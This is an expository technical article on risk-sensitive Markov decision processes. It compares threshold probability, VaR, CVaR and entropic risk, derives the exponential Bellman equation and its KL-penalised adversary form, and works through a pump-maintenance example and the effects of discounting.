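# Risk measures with Bellman recursions, and what they guarantee about catastrophic total cost

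## Total cost, tail risk and the Bellman recursion

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Richard Bellman first formulated the theory in the 1950s, and most of reinforcement learning is now based on it. In the classical theory, the goal is to minimize average cost. This makes sense for an operator who faces the same problem thousands of times, since good and bad luck then cancel. It makes much less sense for keeping a structure safe or avoiding bankruptcy. Rockafellar (2007) uses these two cases in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* to ask who would accept a requirement that holds only on average. A risk measure replaces the average with a number that gives more weight to bad outcomes, but only some risk measures preserve the backward computation that makes an MDP solvable.

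### The model and its recursion

A finite MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and for each state $s$ and action $a$ a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. Each transition has a cost $g(s,a,s')$, and higher is worse. The process runs for $T$ steps from a fixed starting state. The total cost is the sum along one trajectory:

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

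A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, let the rule depend in general on the whole history of states and actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. The policy determines the probability distribution of the total cost $C$, so choosing a policy means choosing one of the achievable distributions.

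For expected cost the choice is easy to compute. Let $V_t(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from time $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$. At the end nothing remains to pay, so $V_T(s) = 0$, and for earlier times

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,g(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,\bigr].$$

This is the Bellman recursion. It fills in a table from the last step back to the first, and the entry for the starting state at time 0 is the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve, including history-dependent policies. The minimising actions form a Markov policy that achieves this cost. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic Markov policies, but the recursion needs only 200 one-step averages.

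Two facts about expectations make this work. Expectations can be taken in stages, so that $E[C] = E\bigl[E[C \mid s_1]\bigr]$, which probabilists call the tower property. And past cost only adds a constant: if the process arrives in state $s$ with a cost $m$ already behind it, the expected total is $m$ plus the expected remainder. The constant $m$ is the same for every action now available, so it drops out of the comparison, and one table entry for $s$ serves every history that ends in $s$. (The minimisation also needs monotonicity, meaning that a lower value at some next state never raises the value now. Threshold probabilities, VaR and CVaR, all defined below, are monotone too, so this property does not tell the criteria apart.)

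An operator has a pump and makes two decisions. At the start she can service the pump for 0.2, which leaves it sound, or skip the service, after which it is sound with probability 0.9 and worn with probability 0.1. In the second step a sound pump runs at no cost. If the pump is worn, she can replace it for 1.5 or run it with a 0.1 probability of a failure that costs 10. Backward recursion gives $V_1(\text{sound}) = 0$ and $V_1(\text{worn}) = \min(1.5,\ 0.1 \times 10) = 1$, so running the worn pump is cheaper on average than replacing it. At the start, $V_0 = \min(0.2,\ 0.1 \times 1) = 0.1$. The policy with the lowest expected cost is therefore to skip the service and run the pump whatever its condition. Its total cost is 10 with probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise.

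### Threshold probability, VaR and CVaR

Whether a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 is acceptable depends on how bad a loss of 10 would be for the operator. The most direct measure of this risk is the threshold probability $P(C \ge c)$, where $c$ is a total cost that she regards as catastrophic. For the pump, $P(C \ge 10) = 0.01$. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe et al., 2025) traces this criterion to work by White in 1993 and states it for rewards, as the probability that the total return falls below a set level.

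The probability of reaching a bad state is the expectation of a variable that equals 1 if the trajectory visits the state and 0 otherwise, so the ordinary Bellman recursion computes it exactly on the original states. The difficulty arises with costs that accumulate along the trajectory.

Value-at-risk (VaR) turns the threshold question round. Fix a small tail probability $\alpha$ and look for the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

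$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$ the pump's VaR is 0, because the cost exceeds 0 with probability only 0.01. VaR and the threshold probability carry the same information in different forms, since $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le z$ holds exactly when $P(C > z) \le \alpha$. But a single VaR does not measure how large the cost is beyond the quantile. If failure cost 10 million instead of 10, the VaR would still be 0. Rockafellar raises this objection to probability constraints in general, because the probability level alone does not show whether a violation would be an inconvenience or a disaster.

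Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as average value-at-risk or expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. For the pump, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 1 per cent of outcomes that cost 10 and another 4 per cent that cost nothing. The average is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(C) = \frac{0.01 \times 10 + 0.04 \times 0}{0.05} = 2.$$

The "worst $\alpha$ share" must have probability exactly $\alpha$, so when a large lump of probability sits at the VaR, the share includes only as much of the lump as is needed to reach $\alpha$. Here the VaR is 0 and no cost lies below it, so averaging all costs at or above the VaR gives the ordinary mean, 0.1. Averaging only the costs strictly above it gives 10. Both are wrong because they include either all of the lump or none of it. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) clarified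 how several competing definitions relate; these agree for continuous distributions but can differ for distributions with lumps. A finite MDP has finitely many trajectories over $T$ steps, so its total cost always comes in lumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev treat this case in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* and note how common it is in models built on scenarios and finite samples.

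A second formula for CVaR avoids the splitting altogether:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{w}\Bigl\{\,w + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,E\bigl[(C-w)^+\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For the pump and $w$ between 0 and 10 the bracket equals $w + 20 \times 0.01 \times (10 - w) = 2 + 0.8w$. Negative values of $w$ only raise it, so the minimum is 2, at $w = 0$, and this minimising $w$ is the VaR.

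The pump problem has three sensible policies, and the criteria disagree about them (with $\alpha = 0.05$ throughout):

| Policy | Expected cost | $P(C \ge 10)$ | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the service, run the pump even if worn | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 2 |
| Skip the service, replace the pump if worn | 0.15 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Service at the start | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An operator who minimises either VaR or expected cost runs the worn pump. Replacement has the highest VaR of the three policies, because a 10 per cent chance of paying 1.5 exceeds the 5 per cent threshold and a 1 per cent chance of paying 10 does not. An operator who minimises CVaR chooses the service.

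Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that adding a small probability of a very large cost to a distribution can change its CVaR by any amount, however small that probability is, while VaR barely changes as long as the probability is smaller than $\alpha$. If the operator adds to her model a one in 10,000 chance of a cost of a million, the CVaR of the first policy jumps from 2 to about 2,002 and its VaR stays at 0. This is an argument for VaR if a statistician suspects a faulty record in the data, but closer to a reason for using CVaR if the concern is catastrophe. However, the computed CVaR is only as good as the model's account of events that have been observed too rarely to estimate their frequency reliably.

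Readers checking these numbers against the literature will find other conventions. Rockafellar writes $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so his 0.95 corresponds to a tail probability of 0.05. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) work with rewards in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, so the bad tail is the lower one and a higher risk value is better.

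### Coherence, law invariance and the adversary

A risk measure $\rho$ is coherent if it satisfies four conditions. If a cost $X$ is at least as high as a cost $Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$. Adding a sure amount $m$ to a cost adds $m$ to its value. Multiplying a cost by a positive factor multiplies its value by the same factor. Finally, $\rho$ is convex, meaning that the value of a weighted average of two costs is at most the same weighted average of their values. Given the scaling condition, convexity is equivalent to $\rho(X+Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$, so pooling two risks never increases their total value.

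CVaR is coherent. VaR satisfies the first three conditions but fails the last, which matters in sequential problems because the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the per-period VaRs. Suppose the pump's gamble, a cost of 10 with probability 0.01, recurs independently over six periods. At $\alpha = 0.05$, each period has a VaR of 0, so the six VaRs sum to 0. But the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^6$, or about 0.0585, which is above 0.05, so the VaR of the total is 10. The CVaR of each period is 2, and the CVaR of the total is about 10.3, which is below the sum of 12.

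A risk measure is law invariant if any two costs with the same probability distribution have the same value. Expectation, VaR and CVaR are all law invariant. Neither coherence nor law invariance implies the other, since VaR is law invariant but not coherent, and a measure that returns the cost in one designated scenario is coherent but not law invariant. For example, if a fair coin decides the cost and the designated scenario is heads, then "10 on heads" and "10 on tails" get different values despite having the same distribution. Law invariance matters when inferring the threshold probability from a risk measure's value, because that probability also depends only on the distribution of $C$.

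Coherent measures have a second description. On a finite set of outcomes, as Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, set out, a measure is coherent if and only if it equals the worst expected cost over some set of alternative probability distributions. One can picture an adversary who may replace the model's probabilities by any others in the set. For CVaR the set has a simple form, known as the dual form:

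$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi}\, E[\xi\, C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad E[\xi] = 1.$$

The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by its weight $\xi$. No weight may exceed $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must sum to one. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the cap is 20. In the pump example, the adversary raises the probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.20 and lowers the remaining probability from 0.99 to 0.80, which makes the expected cost 2.

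In an MDP the outcome is a whole trajectory, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) treats the cap as a budget for that trajectory. At each step the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product along the trajectory may not exceed $1/\alpha$. If the cap is 20, doubling the chance of wear leaves a factor of 10 for the chance of failure. The highest expected cost the adversary can reach is guaranteed to equal the CVaR only if the factors can depend on the whole history. The paper writes them as functions of the current transition alone, and the highest expected cost can then be lower than the CVaR. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, with a step between them that erases the first result from the state, and the cost is the number of heads. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the CVaR is 4/3, but the restricted adversary reaches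 only 7/6.

The dual form also gives a first example of a risk value that proves something about a catastrophe. Suppose that the total cost is never negative and that $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)$ is below $c$. Then $P(C \ge c)$ is at most $\alpha$, since otherwise the entire worst $\alpha$ share would cost $c$ or more. The adversary can therefore apply the full factor $1/\alpha$ to the event $C \ge c$, and the expected cost that results is at least $c\,P(C \ge c)/\alpha$. Rearranged,

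$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)}{c}.$$

For the policy that runs the worn pump, with $c = 10$, the bound is $0.05 \times 2/10 = 0.01$, which equals the true probability. For the policy of servicing at the start, the bound is 0.001 and the true probability is zero.

### Which criteria allow a recursion, and what the result proves

A small CVaR of the total cost is therefore worth having, but the policy that minimises it is hard to compute. The Bellman recursion relies on the tower property and on past cost dropping out, and threshold probability, VaR and CVaR each lack one of these. Threshold probability is an expectation, so it satisfies the tower property, but past cost does not drop out. After a cost of $m$, the chance that the total reaches $c$ is the chance that the remainder reaches $c - m$, so the best action may change with $m$. A sure past cost of $m$ just adds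 $m$ to VaR or CVaR, but the tower property fails for both, as Hau and colleagues note it does for most risk measures of the total cost.

A static risk measure applies once, to the distribution of total cost over the horizon. A nested risk measure applies a one-step measure at the last stage, then another to the result one stage earlier, and so on back to the start.

Nesting restores the recursion by construction. It also restores time consistency, the requirement that today's ranking of costs agree with tomorrow's. Iancu and colleagues point out that a static measure is easy to specify and explain, whereas the value of a nested one is hard to interpret even if the same familiar measure is used at every stage. However, entropic risk, the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility, is a static measure that also has a Bellman recursion.

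A decision-maker who fears a catastrophic total cost needs to know two things about any criterion. The first is whether a recursion on the original states, with no record of past cost, can compute the criterion and the policy that minimises it. The second is, if so, what can be proved about $P(C \ge c)$ from the computed value.

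## Entropic risk and the exponential Bellman equation

Howard and Matheson (1972) introduced entropic risk to the theory of MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz consider this the first work in the field, and "risk-sensitive" often still means "using the entropic measure". Howard and Matheson maximised a certainty equivalent instead of the expected reward used in the classical theory. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a decision-maker finds exactly as good as the gamble.

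### Constant risk sensitivity

The premise behind entropic risk is that adding the same amount to every possible outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by that amount. For example, if every possible total cost rises by 3, the sure cost that the operator would accept instead of the gamble also rises by 3. Her attitude to the remaining gamble therefore does not depend on the cost already incurred.

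For anyone who minimises the expectation of some function $u$ of the total cost, this premise leaves very little choice. Adding a sure amount $m$ to every lottery must not change how she ranks them, so $u(x+m)$ has to rank all lotteries exactly as $u(x)$ does. Two such functions agree on all lotteries only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

$$u(x+m) = a(m)\,u(x) + b(m).$$

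If $u$ is smooth, differentiating in $x$ gives $u'(x+m) = a(m)\,u'(x)$. The slope of $u$ therefore changes by the same factor over every interval of length $m$, which only constant and exponential slopes do. A constant slope gives expected cost, while an exponentially growing slope gives $u(x) = e^{\beta x}$ with $\beta > 0$, so each further unit of cost raises $u$ by more than the last. *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* cites the general result that, under regularity conditions, the premise is necessary and sufficient for a linear or exponential utility.

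Like any criterion of the form $E[u(C)]$, exponential utility satisfies the tower property, and because of the premise past cost drops out as well.

However, this premise is wrong for an operator with a fixed catastrophe level. Suppose a total cost of 10 would bankrupt her. If she has already paid 9, she should do almost anything to avoid paying 1 more, but if she has paid nothing, a further cost of 1 matters little. Exponential utility requires her to make the same choice in both situations. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) attributes the popularity of exponential utility to its tractable recursion, which still captures risk sensitivity meaningfully. So a decision-maker who cares about $P(C \ge c)$ would be using it as a computable substitute.

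The certainty equivalent for $u(x) = e^{\beta x}$ is the entropic risk measure:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log E\bigl[e^{\beta C}\bigr], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

The logarithm inverts the exponential, so the result is in units of cost. Adding a constant cost $m$ multiplies the expectation by $e^{\beta m}$ and therefore adds $m$ to the value, as the premise requires. The measure is also law invariant.

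Sign conventions vary. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz maximise $-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log E[e^{-\gamma R}]$ for a reward $R$, where positive $\gamma$ means risk aversion. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) maximises $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log E[e^{\lambda R}]$, so negative $\lambda$ means risk aversion. Zhang and colleagues minimise costs, as here, but label positive values of their parameter risk-seeking. That label looks reversed, because minimising $E[e^{\gamma C}]$ with $\gamma > 0$ penalises spread.

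### The recursion, line by line

Take a fixed Markov policy and write $g_t$ for the cost of step $t$. The exponential turns the sum of step costs into a product:

$$e^{\beta C} = e^{\beta g_0}\,e^{\beta g_1}\cdots e^{\beta g_{T-1}}.$$

Let $W_t(s)$ be the expected product of the factors from time $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$. At the end no factors remain, so $W_T(s) = 1$. At an earlier time, condition on the next state $s'$. The current factor $e^{\beta g(s,a,s')}$ is then a known number and comes out of the expectation. The remaining factors depend on the past only through $s'$, so their expectation is $W_{t+1}(s')$. Averaging over $s'$ gives

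$$W_t(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\beta g(s,a,s')}\,W_{t+1}(s').$$

Finally, $V_t(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log W_t(s)$ restores the units of cost. If the operator may also choose the action, the recursion is

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\exp\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,]\bigr), \qquad V_T(s) = 0.$$

This is the exponential Bellman equation. It is the recursion for expected cost with a one-step entropic risk measure in place of the one-step average. Applying the measure stage by stage therefore gives the same number as applying it once to the total cost, so entropic risk is both a static and a nested measure. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, credit the equation to Howard and Matheson and say that, apart from the linear case, no other expected utility has a Bellman equation.

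A programmer can work with either $W$ or $V$. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* combine $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and $e^{\beta g}$ into a single matrix, so that each backward step multiplies a matrix by a vector, as in the ordinary recursion. The only difference is that the rows of this matrix no longer sum to one. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* states that solving for one value of $\beta$ takes on the order of the number of states squared, times the number of actions, times the number of steps. The ordinary recursion takes the same amount of computation.

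The pump from the previous section shows the equation at work. Take $\beta = 0.5$. In the worn state, replacement costs 1.5 for certain. Running the worn pump has the value $2\log(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{5}) \approx 5.51$, although its expected cost is only 1, so the operator replaces it. At the start, skipping the service has the value $2\log(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{0.75}) \approx 0.212$, and the service costs 0.2. She services the pump, by a narrow margin. Other values of $\beta$ lead to other choices:

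| Policy | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the service, run the pump even if worn | 0.129 | 0.310 | 1.81 | 5.40 |
| Skip the service, replace the pump if worn | 0.155 | 0.172 | 0.212 | 0.299 |
| Service at the start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Running the worn pump is best when $\beta$ is below about 0.088, replacing it is best from there to about 0.418, and the service is best above that. Replacement was not the best policy under expected cost, or under VaR or CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$.

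### Why a deterministic Markov policy is enough

So far the policy has depended only on the current state and time. A policy that also used the history, or randomized its actions, might do better. Using the history does help when the objective is a threshold probability.

With the exponential it cannot. Suppose that the process reaches state $s$ at time $t$ with an accumulated cost of $m$. Then

$$E\bigl[e^{\beta C} \mid \text{history}\bigr] = e^{\beta m}\,E\bigl[e^{\beta(\text{remaining cost})} \mid \text{history}\bigr].$$

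The factor $e^{\beta m}$ is positive and the same for every action now available, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

The rest of the proof is by backward induction. Let $W^*_t(s)$ be the value that the recursion computes with the minimisation included, and assume that from time $t+1$ onwards no policy of any kind can achieve less than $W^*_{t+1}(s')$. An action $a$ at time $t$ then leads to an expected product of at least $\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\beta g(s,a,s')}\,W^*_{t+1}(s')$, because all the weights are positive. A policy that randomises between actions gets a weighted average of these numbers, which is never below the smallest. So no policy can do better than to take the action with the smallest number, and that action depends only on $s$ and $t$. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) states as a theorem that, at every finite horizon, some deterministic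 Markov policy does as well as the best history-dependent randomised one.

The best policy may still depend on the time left. Howard and Matheson illustrate this with a three-state taxicab problem, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the best choice in the third state is the second alternative if one transition remains and the first if more remain. For processes of unlimited duration, they looked for the best stationary policy. As the coefficient rises from $-1$ (risk-seeking) to 1, the certainty equivalent of the reward per transition falls from 15.87 to 8.48. Only five of the 18 possible stationary policies are best anywhere in that range.

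As Zhang and colleagues explain, a discount factor makes the risk parameter shrink at each step. The best policy may therefore change over time, even in an infinite-horizon problem.

### What β means

For small $\beta$, a series expansion of the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) \approx E[C] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(C).$$

As $\beta$ tends to 0, only the mean remains. For a normally distributed cost, the approximation is exact at every $\beta$. (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade mistakenly omit the factor 1/2 in the normal case.) For other distributions, the higher moments also matter, and when large costs are rare they soon dominate as $\beta$ grows. The policy that runs the worn pump has a mean cost of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99. At $\beta = 0.05$, the approximation gives 0.125 and the true value is 0.129. At $\beta = 1$, the approximation gives 0.595 and the true value is 5.40.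 Anyone who reads $\beta$ as a weight on variance will therefore badly misjudge its effect on catastrophic costs.

For rare events, it is more useful to interpret $\beta$ through the expectation $E[e^{\beta C}]$. An outcome with probability $p$ and cost $c$ contributes $p\,e^{\beta c}$, while an outcome that costs nothing contributes only its probability. The rare outcome starts to dominate when $p\,e^{\beta c}$ passes 1, which happens at $\beta = \log(1/p)/c$. For the pump, with $p = 0.01$ and $c = 10$, this threshold is about 0.46. If the failure had a probability of one in a million, which is 10,000 times smaller, the threshold would only triple, to about 1.38.

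The same contribution shows what happens as $\beta$ grows. Since $E[e^{\beta C}]$ is at least $p\,e^{\beta c}$,

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) \ge c - \frac{\log(1/p)}{\beta}.$$

Take $c$ to be the highest cost that has positive probability. The entropic risk never exceeds it, and the second term vanishes as $\beta$ grows, so the limit is the worst case, however unlikely. For the pump the lower bound is 5.39 at $\beta = 1$ and 9.54 at $\beta = 10$. (A similar inequality, solved for the probability, leads to the Chernoff bounds on $P(C \ge c)$.)

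All this makes $\beta$ awkward to choose, because it has units. It is measured in "per unit of cost", and multiplying the cost by $k > 0$ changes the risk aversion along with the scale:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(kC) = k\,\mathrm{ERM}_{k\beta}(C).$$

A published value of $\beta$ can't be interpreted without the cost unit. If the pump's costs are in thousands of dollars and $\beta = 0.5$, running the worn pump has a value of 1.81, or 1,810 dollars. If an analyst re-enters the costs in dollars and leaves $\beta$ at 0.5, the value becomes about 9,991 dollars, which is almost the worst case. Changing $\beta$ to 0.0005 would have kept the value at 1,810 dollars.

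Entropic risk thus fails the scaling condition and is not coherent, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) also notes. It is convex and monotone, and adding a sure amount to the cost raises the risk by that amount, but the risk of a combined cost can exceed the sum of the separate risks. Two copies of the pump that always fail together cost 20 with probability 0.01, and at $\beta = 0.5$ their joint entropic risk is 10.8, about three times the sum of their separate risks, 3.62. This is sensible if a loss of 20 is much more than twice as bad as a loss of 10. For independent costs the exponential expectations multiply, so the entropic risks add.

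### One hundred small risks

Consider a process of 100 steps, each of which independently costs 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise costs nothing. There is nothing to decide, and the expected total is 1. At $\beta = 1.65$, the expected factor for one step is

$$0.99 + 0.01\,e^{1.65} \approx 0.99 + 0.01 \times 5.207 = 1.04207.$$

Its logarithm is 0.041209, and dividing by 1.65 gives an entropic risk of 0.024975 per step. The recursion adds this amount 100 times, so $\mathrm{ERM}_{1.65}(C) \approx 2.50$. The mean-variance approximation gives only $1 + 0.825 \times 0.99 \approx 1.82$.

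The value 2.50 is the sure cost that this decision-maker would find as bad as the gamble. It is not a quantile and does not by itself give the chance of exceeding any level. The true probability of a total of 3 or more is about 0.079, and that of 5 or more is about 0.0034.

If a single draw instead decides all 100 steps, the total is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Each step still costs 1 with probability 0.01, and the expected total is still 1, but the entropic risk rises to about 97.2. The recursion computes this correctly if the state records the result of the draw, which it must include anyway to describe the later steps. The entropic recursion therefore distinguishes many small independent risks from one large shared risk without tracking past cost.

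### An adversary who pays for every change

Like CVaR, entropic risk can be described in terms of an adversary who changes the model's probabilities. This adversary faces no cap and may make any change, but has to pay for it. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution $Q$ departs from the model's distribution $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_\omega Q(\omega)\,\log\frac{Q(\omega)}{P(\omega)}.$$

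It is zero if the two distributions are the same, positive if they differ, and infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to an outcome that $P$ excludes. The variational formula, which carries the names of Donsker and Varadhan, is

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) = \max_Q \Bigl\{\,E_Q[C] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)\Bigr\}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Define a particular distribution $Q^*$ by multiplying each outcome's probability by $e^{\beta C}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one: $Q^*(\omega) = P(\omega)\,e^{\beta C(\omega)} / E_P[e^{\beta C}]$. For any $Q$ that excludes whatever $P$ excludes,

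$$\log\frac{Q}{P} = \log\frac{Q}{Q^*} + \log\frac{Q^*}{P} = \log\frac{Q}{Q^*} + \beta C - \log E_P\bigl[e^{\beta C}\bigr].$$

Take expectations under $Q$, divide by $\beta$ and rearrange:

$$E_Q[C] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*).$$

The last term is zero if $Q = Q^*$ and lowers the right-hand side otherwise. So the maximum equals the entropic risk, and $Q^*$ achieves it. *InFlow* (2026), a paper on seasonal energy storage, gives the same formula and maximiser. The notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* print the formula with a minimum and a plus sign. This cannot be right for positive $\beta$, because taking $Q = P$ shows that the minimum is at most the mean, whereas entropic risk is never below the mean.

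In the example of 100 independent steps, the adversary does best by raising the chance of a cost at each step from 0.01 to 0.05. The expected total is then 5.00, the divergence is 4.12 and the penalty is $4.12/1.65 = 2.50$. Subtracting the penalty from the expected total gives 2.50, which agrees with the direct calculation.

### How the penalty splits into steps

In an MDP, $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over whole trajectories. Let $q_t$ be the adversary's transition probabilities at time $t$, which may depend on the entire history. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio $Q/P$ is a sum with one term per step. Taking expectations gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

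$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = E_Q\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_t \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The adversary therefore maximises

$$E_Q\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Bigl(g_t - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_t \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

an ordinary expected sum of step payoffs, and an expected sum has an ordinary Bellman recursion. With the operator choosing actions to minimise the cost, it becomes

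$$V_t(s) = \min_a \max_q \Bigl\{\,\sum_{s'} q(s')\,[\,g(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The inner maximum equals the one-step entropic risk, by the variational formula applied this time to a single step. Substituting this risk for the maximum gives back the exponential Bellman equation.

The pump example provides a check with unequal steps. Take $\beta = 0.5$ and the policy that runs the worn pump. The adversary raises the chance of wear from 0.1 to 0.636 and the chance that a worn pump fails from 0.1 to 0.943, so the overall chance of failure is 0.60. The first change has a divergence of 0.85. The second has a divergence of 1.96 but applies only if the pump is worn, so it adds $0.636 \times 1.96 = 1.25$. The total is about 2.09, which is also the divergence between the adversary's distribution of the final cost and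 the original one. The expected cost under the adversary is 6.00, and subtracting the penalty of $2.09/0.5 = 4.19$ leaves 1.81, the value in the table.

Unlike the CVaR adversary, which must track its remaining budget along the trajectory, the entropic adversary has no budget and incurs the same penalty per unit of divergence at every step, regardless of earlier divergence. Its optimal distortion multiplies $p(s' \mid s,a)$ by $\exp(\beta[g(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')])$ and normalizes the result, which requires only the current state, action and time.

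### Protection against a wrong model

This kind of game appears in robust control, where the designer suspects that the model is wrong and prepares for the worst plausible alternative. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that the robust-control criterion with a KL penalty reduces to the risk-sensitive one. An operator can therefore use the same recursion either because she trusts the model and dislikes large losses, or because she cares only about average cost and distrusts the model.

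For the second operator, the variational formula yields a guarantee. Under any alternative distribution $Q$,

$$E_Q[C] \le \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P).$$

Suppose the true chance of a cost at each of the 100 steps is 0.02, twice what the model assumes. The divergence over the whole process is 0.39, so at $\beta = 1.65$ the guarantee bounds the true mean, which is 2, by $2.50 + 0.24 = 2.74$.

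Some formulations limit the divergence instead of penalizing it, and let the adversary choose any $Q$ within a fixed KL distance of $P$. *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* (2024) links the two versions by treating the risk parameter as the Lagrange multiplier on the limit, which has to be found as part of solving the problem. For long-run average cost, *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) limits the expected divergence per transition and connects the resulting worst case to entropic risk. An operator who can say how wrong her model might be would start from such a limit. If she started from $\beta$, she would have to work out afterwards how much model error it covers.

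Neither version protects against an event that the model leaves out. If the pump can also catch fire but the model gives fire zero probability, every $Q$ that gives fire a positive probability has infinite divergence from $P$. The adversary therefore never chooses such a $Q$, and the guarantee for it is only an infinite bound. Raising $\beta$ does not help, because the entropic risk then approaches only the worst case within the model.

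## Discounted and unbounded horizons

The exponential Bellman equation covers a fixed number of steps and does not discount costs. Many processes have no natural last step, so a modeller may instead discount later costs, average the cost per step, or let the process run until it reaches a terminal state. Entropic risk still has a recursion in all three cases, but discounting makes the best policy depend on time, and in the other two cases a very long, very unlikely trajectory can dominate the value.

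### Discounting makes risk aversion fade

Let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, so that the total cost is $C = \sum_t \gamma^t g_t$. (Some sources write $\beta$ for the discount factor and $\gamma$ for risk aversion.) For a sure cost $c$ now and a random cost $Z$ one step later,

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(c + \gamma Z) = c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log E\bigl[e^{\beta\gamma Z}\bigr] = c + \gamma\,\frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\log E\bigl[e^{\beta\gamma Z}\bigr] = c + \gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma}(Z).$$

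This is the scaling rule for entropic risk with $\gamma$ as the factor. *RASR* (2022) calls the rule positive quasi-homogeneity and bases its recursion on it. Let $V(s;b)$ be the lowest entropic risk, at parameter $b$, of the discounted cost from state $s$ onwards. Then

$$V(s;\beta) = \min_a \mathrm{ERM}_\beta\bigl(g(s,a,s') + \gamma\,V(s';\beta\gamma)\bigr),$$

where the risk measure applies to the random next state $s'$. The parameter is $\beta\gamma$ at the next step and $\beta\gamma^t$ after $t$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it falls to about a third of its initial value in ten steps.

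With a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, a cost of 10 at step $t$ counts for only $10\gamma^t$. Exponential utility is nearly linear over small amounts, so the objective becomes nearly risk-neutral for costs far in the future, even though the operator's attitude to risk has not changed.

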